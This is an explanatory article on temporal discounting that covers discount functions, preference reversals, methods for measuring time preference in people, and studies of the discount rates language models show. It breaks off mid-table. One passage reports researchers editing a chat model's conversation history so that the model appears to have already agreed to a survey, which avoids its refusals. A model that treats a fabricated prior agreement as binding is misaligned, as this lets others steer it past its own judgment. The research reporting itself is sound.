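# Temporal discounting in the value judgments of language models

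## What it means to discount the future

Temporal discounting is the practice of giving a benefit or a harm less weight because it comes later. Economists study it in saving and public investment, psychologists in impulsive behaviour and addiction, and philosophers in questions about what people owe future generations. Researchers have recently also begun to look for it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots.

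Researchers usually test discounting with choices about money. They ask a chatbot whether it would rather have 100 dollars now or 120 dollars in a month, vary the amounts and dates, and calculate from the answers how fast a dollar loses value with delay. A moral choice can have the same outward form. For example, someone running a health programme might have to decide how many lives saved a century from now would justify not saving one life this year.

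We can't infer how someone values future lives from their choices about money. Anyone who takes 100 dollars now over 120 dollars in a month is treating a month's delay as a loss of at least a sixth of the value. At that constant rate, a dollar due in a year is worth about 11 cents today, and one life now outweighs 10^95 lives in a century. Hardly anyone who takes the 100 dollars believes this. They may need the cash for rent or doubt that the second payment will arrive, and neither reason applies to a stranger's life in the next century. Likewise, a person who waits for the 120 dollars may do so because the return is better than their bank offers, and may care very little about the people of 2126. Most measurements of language models so far concern small sums of money, so they are weak evidence about moral judgment.

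### Three discount functions

A discount function gives the present weight of one unit of value received after a given delay. The weight is 1 when there is no delay, and the discount rate is the speed at which it falls. Under exponential discounting that rate is constant. With r as the rate per year and t as the delay in years,

weight = e^(−rt)

where e is about 2.718. Economists who count in whole years often write 1/(1 + ρ)^t instead, with ρ as the yearly rate, and for small rates the two versions nearly agree. The arithmetic is compound interest run backwards. Over long periods small differences in the rate become enormous: at 1 percent a year, one life now counts as much as 2.7 lives in a century; at 3 percent, as much as 19; at 5 percent, as much as about 130.

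The economist Paul Samuelson proposed this rule in 1937. Newall and Peacey (2026) say in *It will be worth it, in the end* that he borrowed it from finance, replacing money with utility (a numerical measure of happiness) and the interest rate with a person's own discount rate. His paper was about how to measure utility, not how people ought to weigh the future, and its treatment of time was a by-product, as Fievet argues in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (2021). Samuelson imagined a person spreading income over a period because this would force the person to compare differences in utility. He thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people actually maximise such a discounted sum, and he rejected any connection between his concept of utility and welfare.

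Economists adopted the formula anyway, both to describe behaviour and as a standard for public policy. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, attributed its success largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest, not to evidence that it was true. Earlier writers, beginning with John Rae in 1834, had explained choices over time by a mixture of motives, including care for one's heirs, self-restraint, the uncertainty of life and the appeal of immediate pleasure. Samuelson's formula combines all of these into one number, so two choosers with the same measured discount rate can have quite different reasons for it.

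Psychologists mostly prefer hyperbolic discounting, which they credit to James Mazur (1987). *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* gives the formula beside the exponential one. A reward of amount A after a delay D has the present value

V = A/(1 + kD)

where k sets the steepness. The discount rate at a delay t works out at k/(1 + kt), so it falls as the delay grows. With k = 0.01 a day, the rate starts at 1 percent a day, drops to about 0.2 percent a day at a delay of one year, and a century out comes to roughly 1 percent a year. A chooser like this is very impatient about next month and nearly indifferent between 2126 and 2127. She still gives anything a century away a weight of only 1/366, because the steep part of the curve comes first.

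The third function is a compromise that economists find easier to calculate with. It is quasi-hyperbolic, or beta-delta, discounting, which Laibson set out in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997). It runs in whole periods, and the weights are

1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, …

Here δ is the share of value that remains after each further period of delay, and β, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the value of everything that does not happen now. This one-time reduction represents present bias. If β equals 1, the function is exponential again. Laibson's illustration uses β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, so a benefit now has a weight of 1, a benefit one period away has a weight of 0.594, and a benefit two periods away has a weight of 0.588, with almost all of the drop occurring in the first period.

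Laibson took this form from Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak, who used it in 1968 to model how much one generation cares about the next ones. He applied it to the conflict between a person's present and later selves, and economists now associate it with undersaving and procrastination.

### A preference reversal

In the original choice between 100 dollars today and 120 dollars in 30 days, a person who discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.01 per day takes the 100 dollars, because the later sum is worth 120/1.3, or about 92 dollars, to her today. If both options are delayed by a year, the 100 dollars in 365 days is worth 100/4.65, or about 22 dollars, and the 120 dollars in 395 days is worth 120/4.95, or about 24 dollars. She now prefers to wait for the larger sum, although the amounts and the 30-day gap between them haven't changed.

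Suppose she makes that plan and, as the year passes, always counts delay from the current day. She sticks to the plan until 50 days before the first payment, when both options are worth about 67 dollars to her. After that, she prefers the 100 dollars. Economists and psychologists call this a preference reversal, in which a person chooses the larger, later option when both are distant but the smaller, sooner one when it is near.

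An exponential discounter's ranking of two dated rewards doesn't change as the dates approach. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2019) prove this in *Measuring Time Preferences*. If one reward comes at date s and another comes τ periods later, then at any earlier date t the weight on the later reward divided by the weight on the sooner one is δ^(s+τ−t)/δ^(s−t), which simplifies to δ^τ. This ratio depends only on the gap between the rewards, so the ranking is the same from a year away as on the day the sooner reward is due. This property is called time consistency, and it means that the chooser still wants to follow the earlier plan when the time comes. Cohen and colleagues also state the converse, that among models that add up discounted utilities with weights depending only on delay, only the exponential is time-consistent.

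The table compares how four choosers make the same two choices. The figures are present values in dollars, and the beta-delta chooser uses Laibson's illustrative numbers with a period of one month.

| Discount function | 100 now or 120 in a month | Choice | Both a year later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.01 a day | 100 or 92 | takes 100 | 22 or 24 | waits for 120 |
| Exponential, 1% a day | 100 or 89 | takes 100 | 2.60 or 2.31 | takes 100 |
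| Exponential, 0.5% a day | 100 or 103 | waits for 120 | 16.1 or 16.7 | waits for 120 |
| Beta-delta, β = 0.6, δ = 0.99 | 100 or 71 | takes 100 | 53 or 63 | waits for 120 |

The two exponential choosers make different choices, but neither reverses her choice as time passes. The beta-delta and hyperbolic choosers both reverse, but at different moments. The beta-delta chooser keeps to her plan until the 100 dollars is available immediately. The exponential formula can describe a reversal only if the small reward is discounted at a steeper rate than the large one. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* points out that this requires two values of k, while the hyperbola needs only one.

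Four decades before Laibson, Robert Strotz asked in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956) whether a person who chooses the best plan today will still follow it later if everything turns out as he expected. In general he will not. If he discounts at a constant rate, he weighs 1957 against 1958 the same way in 1957 as he did in 1956, so he keeps to the division of spending he chose in 1956. With another function of delay, his plan usually stops being the best one as time passes, and he abandons it even though he has learned nothing new. Strotz thought a person could sensibly respond by binding himself in advance, as people do with Christmas savings clubs, or by choosing only among plans he knows he will carry out. He thought it irrational to ignore the inner conflict when planning, but did not consider the conflict irrational in itself.

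Strotz's result applies only when the weight given to a date depends on its distance from the present. His example was drinking champagne on 26 September. If he valued it less because the date was far off, the weight would rise as the day approached, but if he valued it specially because that was his birthday, the weight would not change. By the same logic, a government that permanently fixed its weights for 2050 and 2126 would never reverse itself, whatever the shape of the curve, while one that reapplied a hyperbolic function every year could keep planning sacrifices for the next decade and keep postponing them.

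Time consistency is a fairly weak argument for exponential discounting, because a consistent chooser can still be very impatient. Cheung stresses in *Time Preference* (2024) that a steep exponential discounter is short-sighted, but her preferences do not shift merely because time passes, and the formula does not predict that she will give in to temptation against her own plans. The chooser in the table who discounts at 1 percent a day is consistent, yet she would give practically no weight to a life saved in a century. Consistency constrains the shape of the discount curve but not the rate, and most of the dispute about choosing between lives now and lives later is over the rate.

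A reversal also does not prove that the chooser uses a hyperbolic function internally. Newall and Peacey derive reversals from a different mechanism, in which people weigh the future consistently but can imagine it only up to a limited horizon, and in which picturing one more month takes more attention when that month is close. Their model is theoretical and needs testing, but it gives reason for caution in interpreting k, β and δ. These parameters describe a set of choices and can fit equally well where the causes differ. Such caution is even more important with language models, because their workings are less familiar than those of people.

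### Money, consumption and well-being

All three functions give a weight to "value", which can mean money, consumption or well-being. People can discount each of these at a different rate.

More than 60 percent of the studies of time preferences that Cohen and colleagues found offered people money earlier or later. Inferring a discount rate for well-being directly from such choices requires assuming that people consume each payment on the day it arrives. That holds only for people who cannot borrow or save, or who are completely short-sighted. Suppose someone who can borrow at 10 percent a year is offered 100 dollars today or 120 in a month. However impatient she is, she should choose the 120, borrow 100 today, repay about 101 when the money comes and keep the other 19. Her choice then reflects the interest rate she faces, and the experimenter learns very little about how she values the future.

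Consumption is what people eat, use and enjoy at a given date. A preference for consuming earlier can come from having less now than later. Cheung gives the example of a person who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow. She may dislike waiting, or the second apple may add less satisfaction than the first. An experimenter who ignores this diminishing satisfaction will overestimate her impatience. Similarly, a person who expects a higher income in ten years may want some of it now because it would do her more good now. The American economist Irving Fisher saw that impatience could be separated from the effect of unequal consumption by examining how a person would trade off this year against next if she consumed the same amount in both. Any remaining preference for this year is pure time preference.

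Pure time preference means giving well-being (how well a life goes for the person living it) less weight only because it comes later, apart from risk and growing wealth. Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone should do this. Frederick and colleagues draw the same distinction, using "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including uncertainty and changing tastes, and "time preference" only for the preference for having utility sooner.

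A person can consistently demand 5 percent interest on a loan, want to spend a little more this year because she expects a raise, and think that her happiness at sixty matters exactly as much as her happiness at thirty. A saved life belongs in the same category as well-being, because nobody can invest it for a return, and it is worth no less to the person who lives it when the average income has doubled. A chatbot that discounted future deaths at a bank's interest rate would be applying a rate meant for money to well-being, which would need justification.

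### Who the choice is for

People in these experiments normally choose for themselves, but a language model may be choosing for itself, for a user or for the public. A question such as "Which do you prefer?" does not specify whom the model is choosing for.

Asking a model to choose for itself between money now and a larger sum in a month is odd, because the model has nothing to spend the money on and will not wait out the month. Its answer may follow what people tend to write about such offers, or what its developer rewarded in training, and it is hard to say what a right answer would be. When the model advises a user, some answers are better than others, depending on the user's debts, age and plans. Waiting for the larger sum suits a person with savings but can be ruinous for someone about to be evicted. The model's own pattern of choices ought to matter very little when it gives such advice.

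Public choices involve the social discount rate, the rate at which a public body converts future costs and benefits into present ones. The people who bear the costs are often not the people who benefit, many of whom may not yet be born. Strotz saw a smaller version of this problem within a single life, since he regarded the individual over time as "an infinity of individuals". He compared them to a family of brothers in which the eldest always divides the estate's income according to his own weights, then dies within the year and is replaced by the next. The people of the next century are worse placed than the younger brothers, because they never get a turn at deciding what happens now. Two experiments with the same sums and delays could therefore measure different things if one asked a model to speak for itself and the other asked it to advise a ministry.

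### How a language model comes to choose

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The program splits the prompt into tokens and passes them through a long series of numerical operations, whose settings come from training, to produce a score for every token that could come next. It turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers. Many current models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer, which then depends on that reasoning as well as on the prompt. No step in this process has to involve a discount function. A model may use one in its written reasoning, but it can also answer "120 dollars in a month" without showing any calculation.

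In the case of a language model, "preference" means a stable pattern of choices, not a feeling such as a craving for the money or a dislike of waiting. Economists have long used the word in a similarly narrow sense. Fievet explains that in the approach Samuelson came to favour, a utility function is an economist's tool that merely records how a person ranks the options and need not correspond to anything in the person's head. We cannot tell from a list of a model's choices whether it has feelings of any kind.

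*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) defines temporal preference by how much the timing of an outcome changes the value that an agent puts on it. Each option has a reward r and a delay t. A weight λ(t), which is the discount function, shrinks the reward according to the delay, and the agent picks the option with the larger λ(t) × r. The paper treats the shape of λ in language models as an open question, to be answered by fitting curves to choices.

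Under this definition, choices must show the pattern before anyone fits a curve to them. They should stay the same when an experimenter changes something irrelevant, such as the order of the options, and change when she alters the amounts or dates enough. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, on 960 investment questions. Each offered 20,000 dollars in six months or between 100,000 and 500,000 dollars in ten years. Some questions set a deadline of one to five years, which only the six-month option could meet. The model still picked the ten-year option about half the time. Its choices depended on the order of the options and hardly at all on the size of the reward, so the even split did not mean that it found the two options equally good.

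When the question had no deadline, the same small model kept its choice after the experimenters swapped the order of the options, so in that setting it did have a preference in the sense used here. Several leading models, including o3, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the option that could meet the deadline in 95 to 100 percent of cases. This tests whether a model respects a time limit on an investment, and a model can pass with any view, or none, about lives in the next century. One could still calculate a value of k from the small model's answers under a deadline, but it would describe only how the model responds to the order of the options.

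## How time preferences are measured in people and in language models

Researchers cannot observe a discount rate directly, so they infer it from the indifference point, the amount at which a person switches between the sooner and the later option. Their methods differ mostly in how they look for that point, and Cheung notes that none of them is a gold standard.

### Four instruments

Economists most often measure time preferences with a price list, an ordered set of choices in which one amount changes from row to row. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) fixed the later payment at an amount between $40 and $52 and lowered the sooner payment by $2 per row. Here is part of such a list, with an imaginary participant's answers.

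| Today | In 12 months | Her choice | Yearly rate that makes the two equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $36 | $40 | today | 11% |
| $34 | $40 | today | 16% |
| $32 | $40 | today | 22% |
| $30 | $40 | waits | 29% |
| $28 | $40 | waits | 36% |

She switches between 32 and 30 dollars, so her rate lies between 22 and 29 percent. Researchers usually take the midpoint, here 31 dollars, as the indifference point. With x₁ as the sooner amount, x₂ as the later one and t as the years between them, the exponential rate is

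r = ln(x₂/x₁)/t

which gives ln(40/31), or about 25 percent a year. The same answer fits a hyperbolic chooser with k = 0.0008 a day. One list cannot tell the two functions apart, and a researcher who wants to know the shape of the curve needs several lists with different delays.

The size of the steps between offers matters, especially when the delay is short. Someone who discounts at 5 percent a year values 40 dollars in a month at 39.83 dollars today. On a list with 2-dollar steps, she takes 40 dollars today but waits when the offer drops to 38, so her estimated value is the midpoint, 39 dollars, which implies a rate of 30 percent a year. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) tested language models using steps of 10 cents on 100 dollars for the one-month delay, which measures the rate to within about 1.2 percentage points.

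Psychologists often prefer a fixed questionnaire of 27 choices between money today and more money later, which Kirby and colleagues published in 1999 in a study comparing heroin users with other people. *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025), which used the questionnaire in the United States and Japan, gives 80 dollars today or 85 dollars in 157 days as a typical item. Under the hyperbolic formula the two are equal when k is (85/80 − 1)/157, or 0.0004 a day, so anyone who takes the 80 dollars has a higher k. Another item offers 31 dollars today or 85 dollars in a week, and only someone with a k above 0.25 takes the 31. The other items test different values of k, and the scorer picks the k consistent with the most answers. *Stress hormones predict hyperbolic time-discount rates six months later in adults* (2011) describes the usual procedure, which estimates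 a separate k for small, medium and large rewards and then takes their geometric mean. In Kirby's data k was about 0.025 a day for the heroin users and 0.013 for the comparison group, a rate at which 85 dollars in 157 days is worth 28 dollars today.

Titration adapts each question to the previous answer. Suppose a researcher offers 100 dollars today or 150 in a month, and the participant chooses to wait. The researcher lowers the later amount to 125, and she takes the 100 dollars. The researcher then tries 137.50, and continues this way, each time halving the range in which her indifference point can lie. If she discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.01 a day, that point is 130 dollars, and seven questions are enough to find it to within a dollar. Older studies did something similar by hand. In *Depressive patients are more impulsive and inconsistent in intertemporal choice behavior* (2011),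 an experimenter turned over 27 index cards one after another and recorded an indifference point for each delay.

The method is quick, but one careless early answer can send the search into the wrong half of the range. Cheung adds that some economists distrust it when the money is real, because a participant who sees how it works can pretend to be impatient to get better offers.

James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger introduced the convex time budget in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets* (2012). The participant divides a budget between two dates instead of choosing one option or the other. For example, she might have 100 tokens, each worth 16 cents if assigned to today or 20 cents if assigned to a date a year away. If she assigns 40 tokens to today and 60 to the later date, she gets $6.40 now and $12 in a year.

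A person for whom every extra dollar is worth the same would put all her tokens on one date. Dividing them suggests that additional dollars on the same date are worth less and less to her. Suppose the value of a payment c is c^a, where a is 1 if all dollars count equally and smaller if later dollars add less. Let P be the number of dollars she gains later for each dollar she gives up now, in this case 1.25. Her best division then satisfies

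ln(c₁/c₂) = (rt − ln P)/(1 − a)

where c₁ is the sooner payment and c₂ the later one. One budget leaves both r and a unknown, but a second one with a different P settles them. If she puts 62 tokens on today when a token is worth 20 cents on either date, the two answers together give an a of about 0.8 and a rate of about 10 percent a year.

### What distorts the estimates in people

The price list, the questionnaire and titration all treat the value of money as proportional to its amount unless the researcher corrects for this. Consider a person who is indifferent between 100 dollars now and 130 dollars in a year. If value is proportional to amount, her continuously compounded discount rate is 26 percent. But if her satisfaction rises with the square root of the amount, 130 dollars is worth only 14 percent more to her than 100 dollars, and her rate is 13 percent.

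Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008), in *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, corrected for the falling value of extra money by giving a sample of Danish adults choices about risk as well as choices about time. Choices between gambles and certain payments can reveal how fast that value falls. For example, someone who values money by its square root will accept 25 dollars for certain in place of an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. Most participants disliked risk, and fitting both sets of choices together lowered the estimated discount rate to about 10 percent a year. An earlier Danish study without the correction estimated 28 percent.

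Researchers still dispute whether this is the right correction. Cheung reports that when researchers measure the value of extra money from choices over time, as in the convex time budget, they find that it hardly falls over the sums involved. If so, the gambles reflect some other dislike of risk, and the correction based on them makes people look too patient. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2014) argue in *Discounting Behavior* that a discount rate applies to satisfaction at a date, not to money. Claims about the shape of the discount curve, such as that the rate changes with delay, therefore need to control for the value of extra money and use choices over several delays.

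Doubt about whether a later payment will arrive raises estimates of people's discount rates. A person with no impatience who sees a one in ten chance that the later payment will never arrive needs 111 dollars next month to give up 100 dollars today. The researcher would estimate her discount rate at over 120 percent a year. Having to come back to collect the money has a similar effect. Enke and colleagues tried to remove both problems in one of their experiments by paying people in vouchers for a food delivery service. Every voucher appeared in the participant's account within ten hours, regardless of when it became usable, and the participant got a reminder the day before that date.

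The vouchers' seven-day limit also made it harder to move their value to another date. When the offer is cash, a person who can borrow or save has good reason to compare it with market interest rates, however patient she is. Some economists therefore use food or tedious work instead of money. Others think that participants rarely consider their bank accounts, and *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2023), an earlier version of the paper by Enke and colleagues, lists this among the reasons experiments with money remain so common. These experiments are also cheap and easy to run, and their results predict behaviour such as saving and exercise.

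Researchers can limit the effect of present bias on a choice by delaying the sooner payment as well as the later one. In the beta-delta model, a payment today has a weight of 1 and a payment in a month has a weight of βδ. Postponing both by a month changes the weights to βδ and βδ², so β no longer affects the choice. The delay also makes the two payments about equally doubtful and troublesome to collect. To measure present bias, researchers compare choices made with and without the delay. A better test is to ask the original question again when the sooner payment is due, but that takes longer and some participants drop out.

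The evidence so far suggests that people show similar time preferences whether the money is real or hypothetical. Cheung cites two recent meta-analyses in which hypothetical payment made no difference to estimates of impatience or present bias, though he still advises economists to pay real money where they can. Choices about health or about dates decades away are nearly always hypothetical, since nobody can carry them out in an experiment.

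### Hyperbolic choices without any delay

Even with these precautions, a curve fitted to people's choices may reflect how hard the questions are. To value 40 dollars received in a year, a person has to combine the amount, the delay and their own impatience, which few people can do precisely in their heads. Enke and colleagues tested whether this difficulty alone could produce hyperbolic choices.

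In one experiment, 500 people completed 18 ordinary price lists and 18 lists with the same numbers but no delay. Where an ordinary list offered "40 dollars in 12 months", the matching list offered 40 dollars reduced by 4 percent 12 times and paid immediately. The correct value is 24.51 dollars, and people who gave a different answer could lose real money. Impatience and temptation could not affect the answers to these lists because no payment was delayed.

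People still showed the hyperbolic pattern. They valued payments too low after a few rounds of shrinking and far too high after many. In the ordinary lists, the yearly rate implied by their choices fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year of delay. In the lists without delay, it fell by 4.8 points for every 12 rounds, or 86 percent as much. People who gave a low value to a shrunk payment also tended to give a low value to the matching delayed payment (correlation 0.34).

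A separate experiment with 645 people tested for signs of error in ordinary choices about delayed money. After each list of choices, participants said how certain they were that the value they had given was their true one, and they answered two of the lists twice. They expressed some doubt about 75 percent of their decisions and changed their answers in 60 percent of the repeated ones. The implied yearly discount rate fell between delays of about one month and 84 months, by a factor of 4.5 when people were unsure and by a factor of 2 when they were certain. Among decisions that showed neither doubt nor inconsistency, the fall was a tenth as large as among the rest.

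*Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting* also reports an experiment that deliberately made the questions harder. It gave 302 people lists of choices in which either the payment or the delay was written as arithmetic, with 25 seconds to answer. For example, 40 dollars appeared as "(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)-12". Average uncertainty rose from 21.7 to 35.2 percent, the share of inconsistent answers rose from 60.4 to 67.2 percent, and choices became more hyperbolic.

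Enke and colleagues conclude that errors account for most of the decline in measured rates, perhaps 90 percent. The evidence that errors can produce this pattern is strong, but the exact share is less secure because it assumes that people who were certain and consistent differ from the others only in making fewer mistakes. Part of the pattern may also come from the lists. After 84 rounds, $40 shrinks to $1.30, which is below the lowest offer on the list, so errors at that end can only make a person look too patient.

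Fitting the beta-delta model to the lists without delay gives a β of 0.85, which most economists would read as clear present bias, although the task involved no present or future. Comparing choices with and without a delay before the sooner payment avoids this mistake. That comparison showed no effect in the lists without delay, and in the ordinary lists the effect was no larger among people who doubted their answers. Language models may also calculate badly or fall back on a rule of thumb, so a hyperbolic curve fitted to their answers is poor evidence of a human-like pull toward the present.

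### When the respondent is a language model

A person usually answers a price list once. A model can answer the same question hundreds of times, with no memory of earlier attempts, and its answers can vary, so researchers record how often it chooses to wait at each amount. Fish and colleagues asked each question 20 times. That is enough to detect a clear preference, but the results are noisy near the switching point, where a model that waits half the time could easily appear to wait in 30 or 70 percent of cases. Because the 20 answers come from one model, they show how variable its output is but cannot show how much different choosers disagree, as answers from 20 people would.

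If the model's internal scores are accessible, a researcher can read the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B" directly instead of sampling repeated answers. This works well for a model that answers immediately. If the model reasons first, its final probabilities depend on the reasoning it wrote in that run, so the researcher still has to sample the reasoning many times.

The order of the options needs more attention in studies of language models than it usually gets in studies of people. Fish and colleagues put the sooner payment first in half of the repetitions and second in the rest. This cancels a mild preference for one position but can hide a strong one, such as that of the small model Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested under a deadline. Researchers therefore have to examine the results for each order separately before they calculate a discount rate.

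Language models may have seen published questionnaires in training, a problem that hardly exists with human participants. The Kirby items have been in print since 1999, together with scoring rules and typical results, so a model's answers could reproduce what the literature reports about people, or what it treats as sensible. *CogBench* (2024), a set of psychology experiments adapted for language models, generates new questions for every task except temporal discounting, where it uses fixed items from a study of people. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave models the original Kirby questionnaire and then a titration version, which kept the sooner amount and the delay but varied the later amount up to 20 times the sooner one. The two versions gave very different values of k for the same models. Memorised answers may explain the difference, but so may titration itself, which can produce a switching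 point even when the answers are erratic. In one case a model chose 47 dollars today over 924 dollars in 160 days but then chose to wait for 925 dollars, even though it gave almost the same written argument for taking the money today both times.

Models sometimes decline to answer, or reply that an AI system has no preferences. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) avoided this by editing the conversation history, which a chat model receives again with every new question, so that the model appeared to have already agreed to take part in a survey. This produces a complete set of data, but the results describe what the model chooses after an agreement it never gave, and a user who asked the same question in an ordinary chat might get a refusal. Discarding the refusals instead would bias the estimate if the model declined some kinds of offers more often than others.

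Payment is always hypothetical for a model. The meta-analyses on human participants compare hypothetical payments with real ones, but they do little to validate hypothetical payments for models, because a model has no use for a real payment. Goli and Singh told the model that it was a survey participant "paid in tokens", a unit chosen to avoid differences between currencies. They repeated the test with Danish kroner and US dollars in case the word "tokens" caused odd behaviour.

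Studies also differ in the role they give the model. Fish and colleagues told the model that it was "making a choice for a user" between 100 dollars now and a larger sum later, and asked it to explain its decision. Goli and Singh had it answer as a participant, at first without any explanation. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) varied the identity, location and institutional role in the prompt, and proposed measuring how much a model's choices change between a prompt that favours the future and one that favours the present. A model whose choices change a lot has no single discount rate to report, although a good adviser may be right to change its choices when the user's circumstances change.

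The two studies also used different payment dates. Goli and Singh placed the sooner payment a month after the day of the question, to keep present bias out of the estimate, and the later payment up to three years after that day. Fish and colleagues offered the sooner payment immediately and the later one up to five years after the question. A difference between the two studies' discount rates could therefore come from the role, the dates, the unit of payment or the models, and separating these would take further experiments.

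### Competency and reliability

Researchers can always calculate a discount rate from a model's answers, even if the model cannot do the arithmetic or answers at random. Fish and colleagues therefore report two other scores with each rate.

A competency test checks whether the model can apply a given discount rate. The researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying that the user wanted decisions consistent with a specific yearly interest rate, between 1 and 20 percent, compounded continuously, so that each question had a correct answer. At 10 percent, 100 dollars today equals 110.52 dollars in a year, so the model should take the money now when the later offer is 109 or 110 dollars and wait when it is 111 or 112. The score is the share of correct answers on close cases like these, and guessing would give about one half.

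If a model fails this test, its answers to the open question may reflect calculation errors, like those of the people who misjudged a payment after several rounds of shrinking. Passing shows only that the model can discount correctly when given a rate. Without one, it may still use a rule of thumb or repeat a phrase about the "time value of money".

The reliability score measures how well a single rate fits all the model's choices. A perfectly consistent chooser always waits above her indifference point and never below it, so a graph of her choices is a single step. The researchers compare the model's graph with the step for each rate from 0 to 20 percent, in increments of 0.1 percentage points. The estimated rate is the one whose step is closest to the model's graph, and the reliability score is 1 minus the average distance between the two.

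For example, the one-year list runs from 101 to 120 dollars. Suppose a model never waits for 105 dollars or less, waits in 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of cases for 106, 107, 108 and 109 dollars, and always waits for 110 or more. The best-fitting step from never waiting to always waiting falls between 107 and 108 dollars, which corresponds to a rate of roughly 7 percent. The model's choices differ from this step by 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 at those four amounts. The average difference across all 20 amounts is 0.06, so the model's reliability is 0.94.

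A model that answered this list by tossing a coin would still score about 0.5, so the scale is less demanding than it looks. Fish and colleagues calculate the main score from all four delays together, so a low score may mean that the model is erratic, or that it is consistent at each delay but uses a higher discount rate for one month than for five years, as a hyperbolic chooser would. Scoring each delay separately distinguishes these cases. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored at least 0.89 at every delay but 0.84 overall, partly because it was especially impatient about the one-month offers.

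A more basic check, which needs no discount function, is whether a model chooses to wait more often when the later payment is larger and less often when it is further away. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) applied this check to a wide grid of amounts and delays, with later payments of about 25, 55 and 85 dollars. Most of the models it tested failed, including several that reason before answering.

A model that ignores the dates and always takes the larger sum also gets a perfect reliability score of 1, because its choices fit a discount rate of zero exactly. It may pass the competency test as well, because that prompt draws its attention to the dates. A researcher can detect such a model by offering the same sum at different delays. Someone who discounts at 5 percent a year should choose 111 dollars in a year over 100 dollars now, but should want at least 128 dollars if the wait is five years.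 This comparison would not work for choices about lives, because someone who has thought about delay and decided that it should make no difference also picks the larger number every time. To distinguish that view from a failure to consider the dates, a researcher would have to look at the reasons given, or ask the model to apply another rate and see whether its choices change.

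## The discount rates that models show in choices about money

Published discount rates for language models range from zero to more than 200 percent a year. Some researchers report a daily k, some a yearly rate with continuous compounding and some an ordinary yearly rate, so the figures are hard to compare directly. It helps to convert each one into the sum in a year's time that the model treats as equal to 100 dollars now. That sum is about 105 dollars at a discount rate of 5 percent a year and 300 dollars at 200 percent.

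### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The oldest models show the highest discount rates. In 2023, Goli and Singh had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between 1,000 tokens in one month and a larger number later. The later option came one to 36 months after the sooner one and paid a yearly return of 5 to 200 percent. At 50 percent, for example, the model could have 1,500 tokens in 13 months. They presented every combination in 22 languages, 100 times each to GPT-3.5 and 10 times each to GPT-4, which cost far more to run.

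GPT-3.5 chose the later payment 22 percent of the time. Only the length of the delay affected its choices, and raising the return from 5 to 200 percent made no difference. When both payments fell on the same date, the model did respond to the amounts. Goli and Singh call this a lexicographic preference, meaning that the model chooses by date first and uses the amount only to break ties. The label is slightly imprecise, because a strictly lexicographic chooser would never wait. Goli and Singh calculated no discount rate for GPT-3.5 because no discount function fits choices that ignore the return.

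GPT-4 did wait more often when the return was higher, although it waited only 16 percent of the time overall. To get a rate from these choices, Goli and Singh assumed that the probability of taking the sooner option is

P = S^(1/μ) / (S^(1/μ) + L^(1/μ))

where S and L are the present values of the two options and μ measures noise. When μ is close to 0, the model nearly always takes the more valuable option, and when μ is very large, it picks at random. They then looked for the discount rate and the μ that made GPT-4's actual choices most probable.

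GPT-4's discount rate was between 172 and 195 percent a year in ten languages that can describe the future in the present tense, as German can, and between 195 and 221 percent in the other twelve. Earlier research found that speakers of the first group of languages save more, and GPT-4's answers were likewise somewhat more patient in those languages. This evidence is suggestive at best, because GPT itself translated the prompts and the order of the languages from patient to impatient changed considerably between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

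At a discount rate of 200 percent a year, 1,000 tokens in one month are worth as much as 3,000 tokens in 13 months. That was the highest return offered, so the estimate mostly reflects GPT-4 turning down nearly every later payment. Its exact size depends on the minority of questions in which the model chose to wait.

The discount rate also depended on the unit of payment. It was 119 percent for US dollars in English and 129 percent for Danish kroner in Danish. Asking GPT-4 to reason before choosing raised the share of choices in which it waited to 34.5 percent and lowered the rates for tokens to between 121 and 147 percent. All of these rates are higher than those in the human studies that Goli and Singh cite for comparison, which were below 100 percent, and between 4 and 30 percent for US dollars.

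Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, reached a similar result with a different design. They gave nine models a choice between 1,000 dollars after a delay of one month to 50 years and a smaller sum now. Six models failed a basic competence test. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and two of the Llama 2 models sometimes chose zero dollars now over a positive sum later, and the answers of two smaller models did not fall steadily with delay. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro passed, and all three discounted more steeply than the people in a 1991 experiment with the same design. The paper's conclusion that language models discount more than people therefore rests on three models. The hyperbolic curve fitted Gemini's choices badly, with an R² of 0.57, compared with 0.97 or more for the other two.

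### Sixteen models choosing for a user

*EconEvals*, by Fish and colleagues, provides the most thorough measurements so far. They tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. The models chose between 100 dollars now and a later payment of up to 105 dollars after one month, 115 after six months, 120 after a year and 250 after five years.

| Model | Implied yearly rate | Competency | Reliability |
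|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| o4-mini | 3.9% | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
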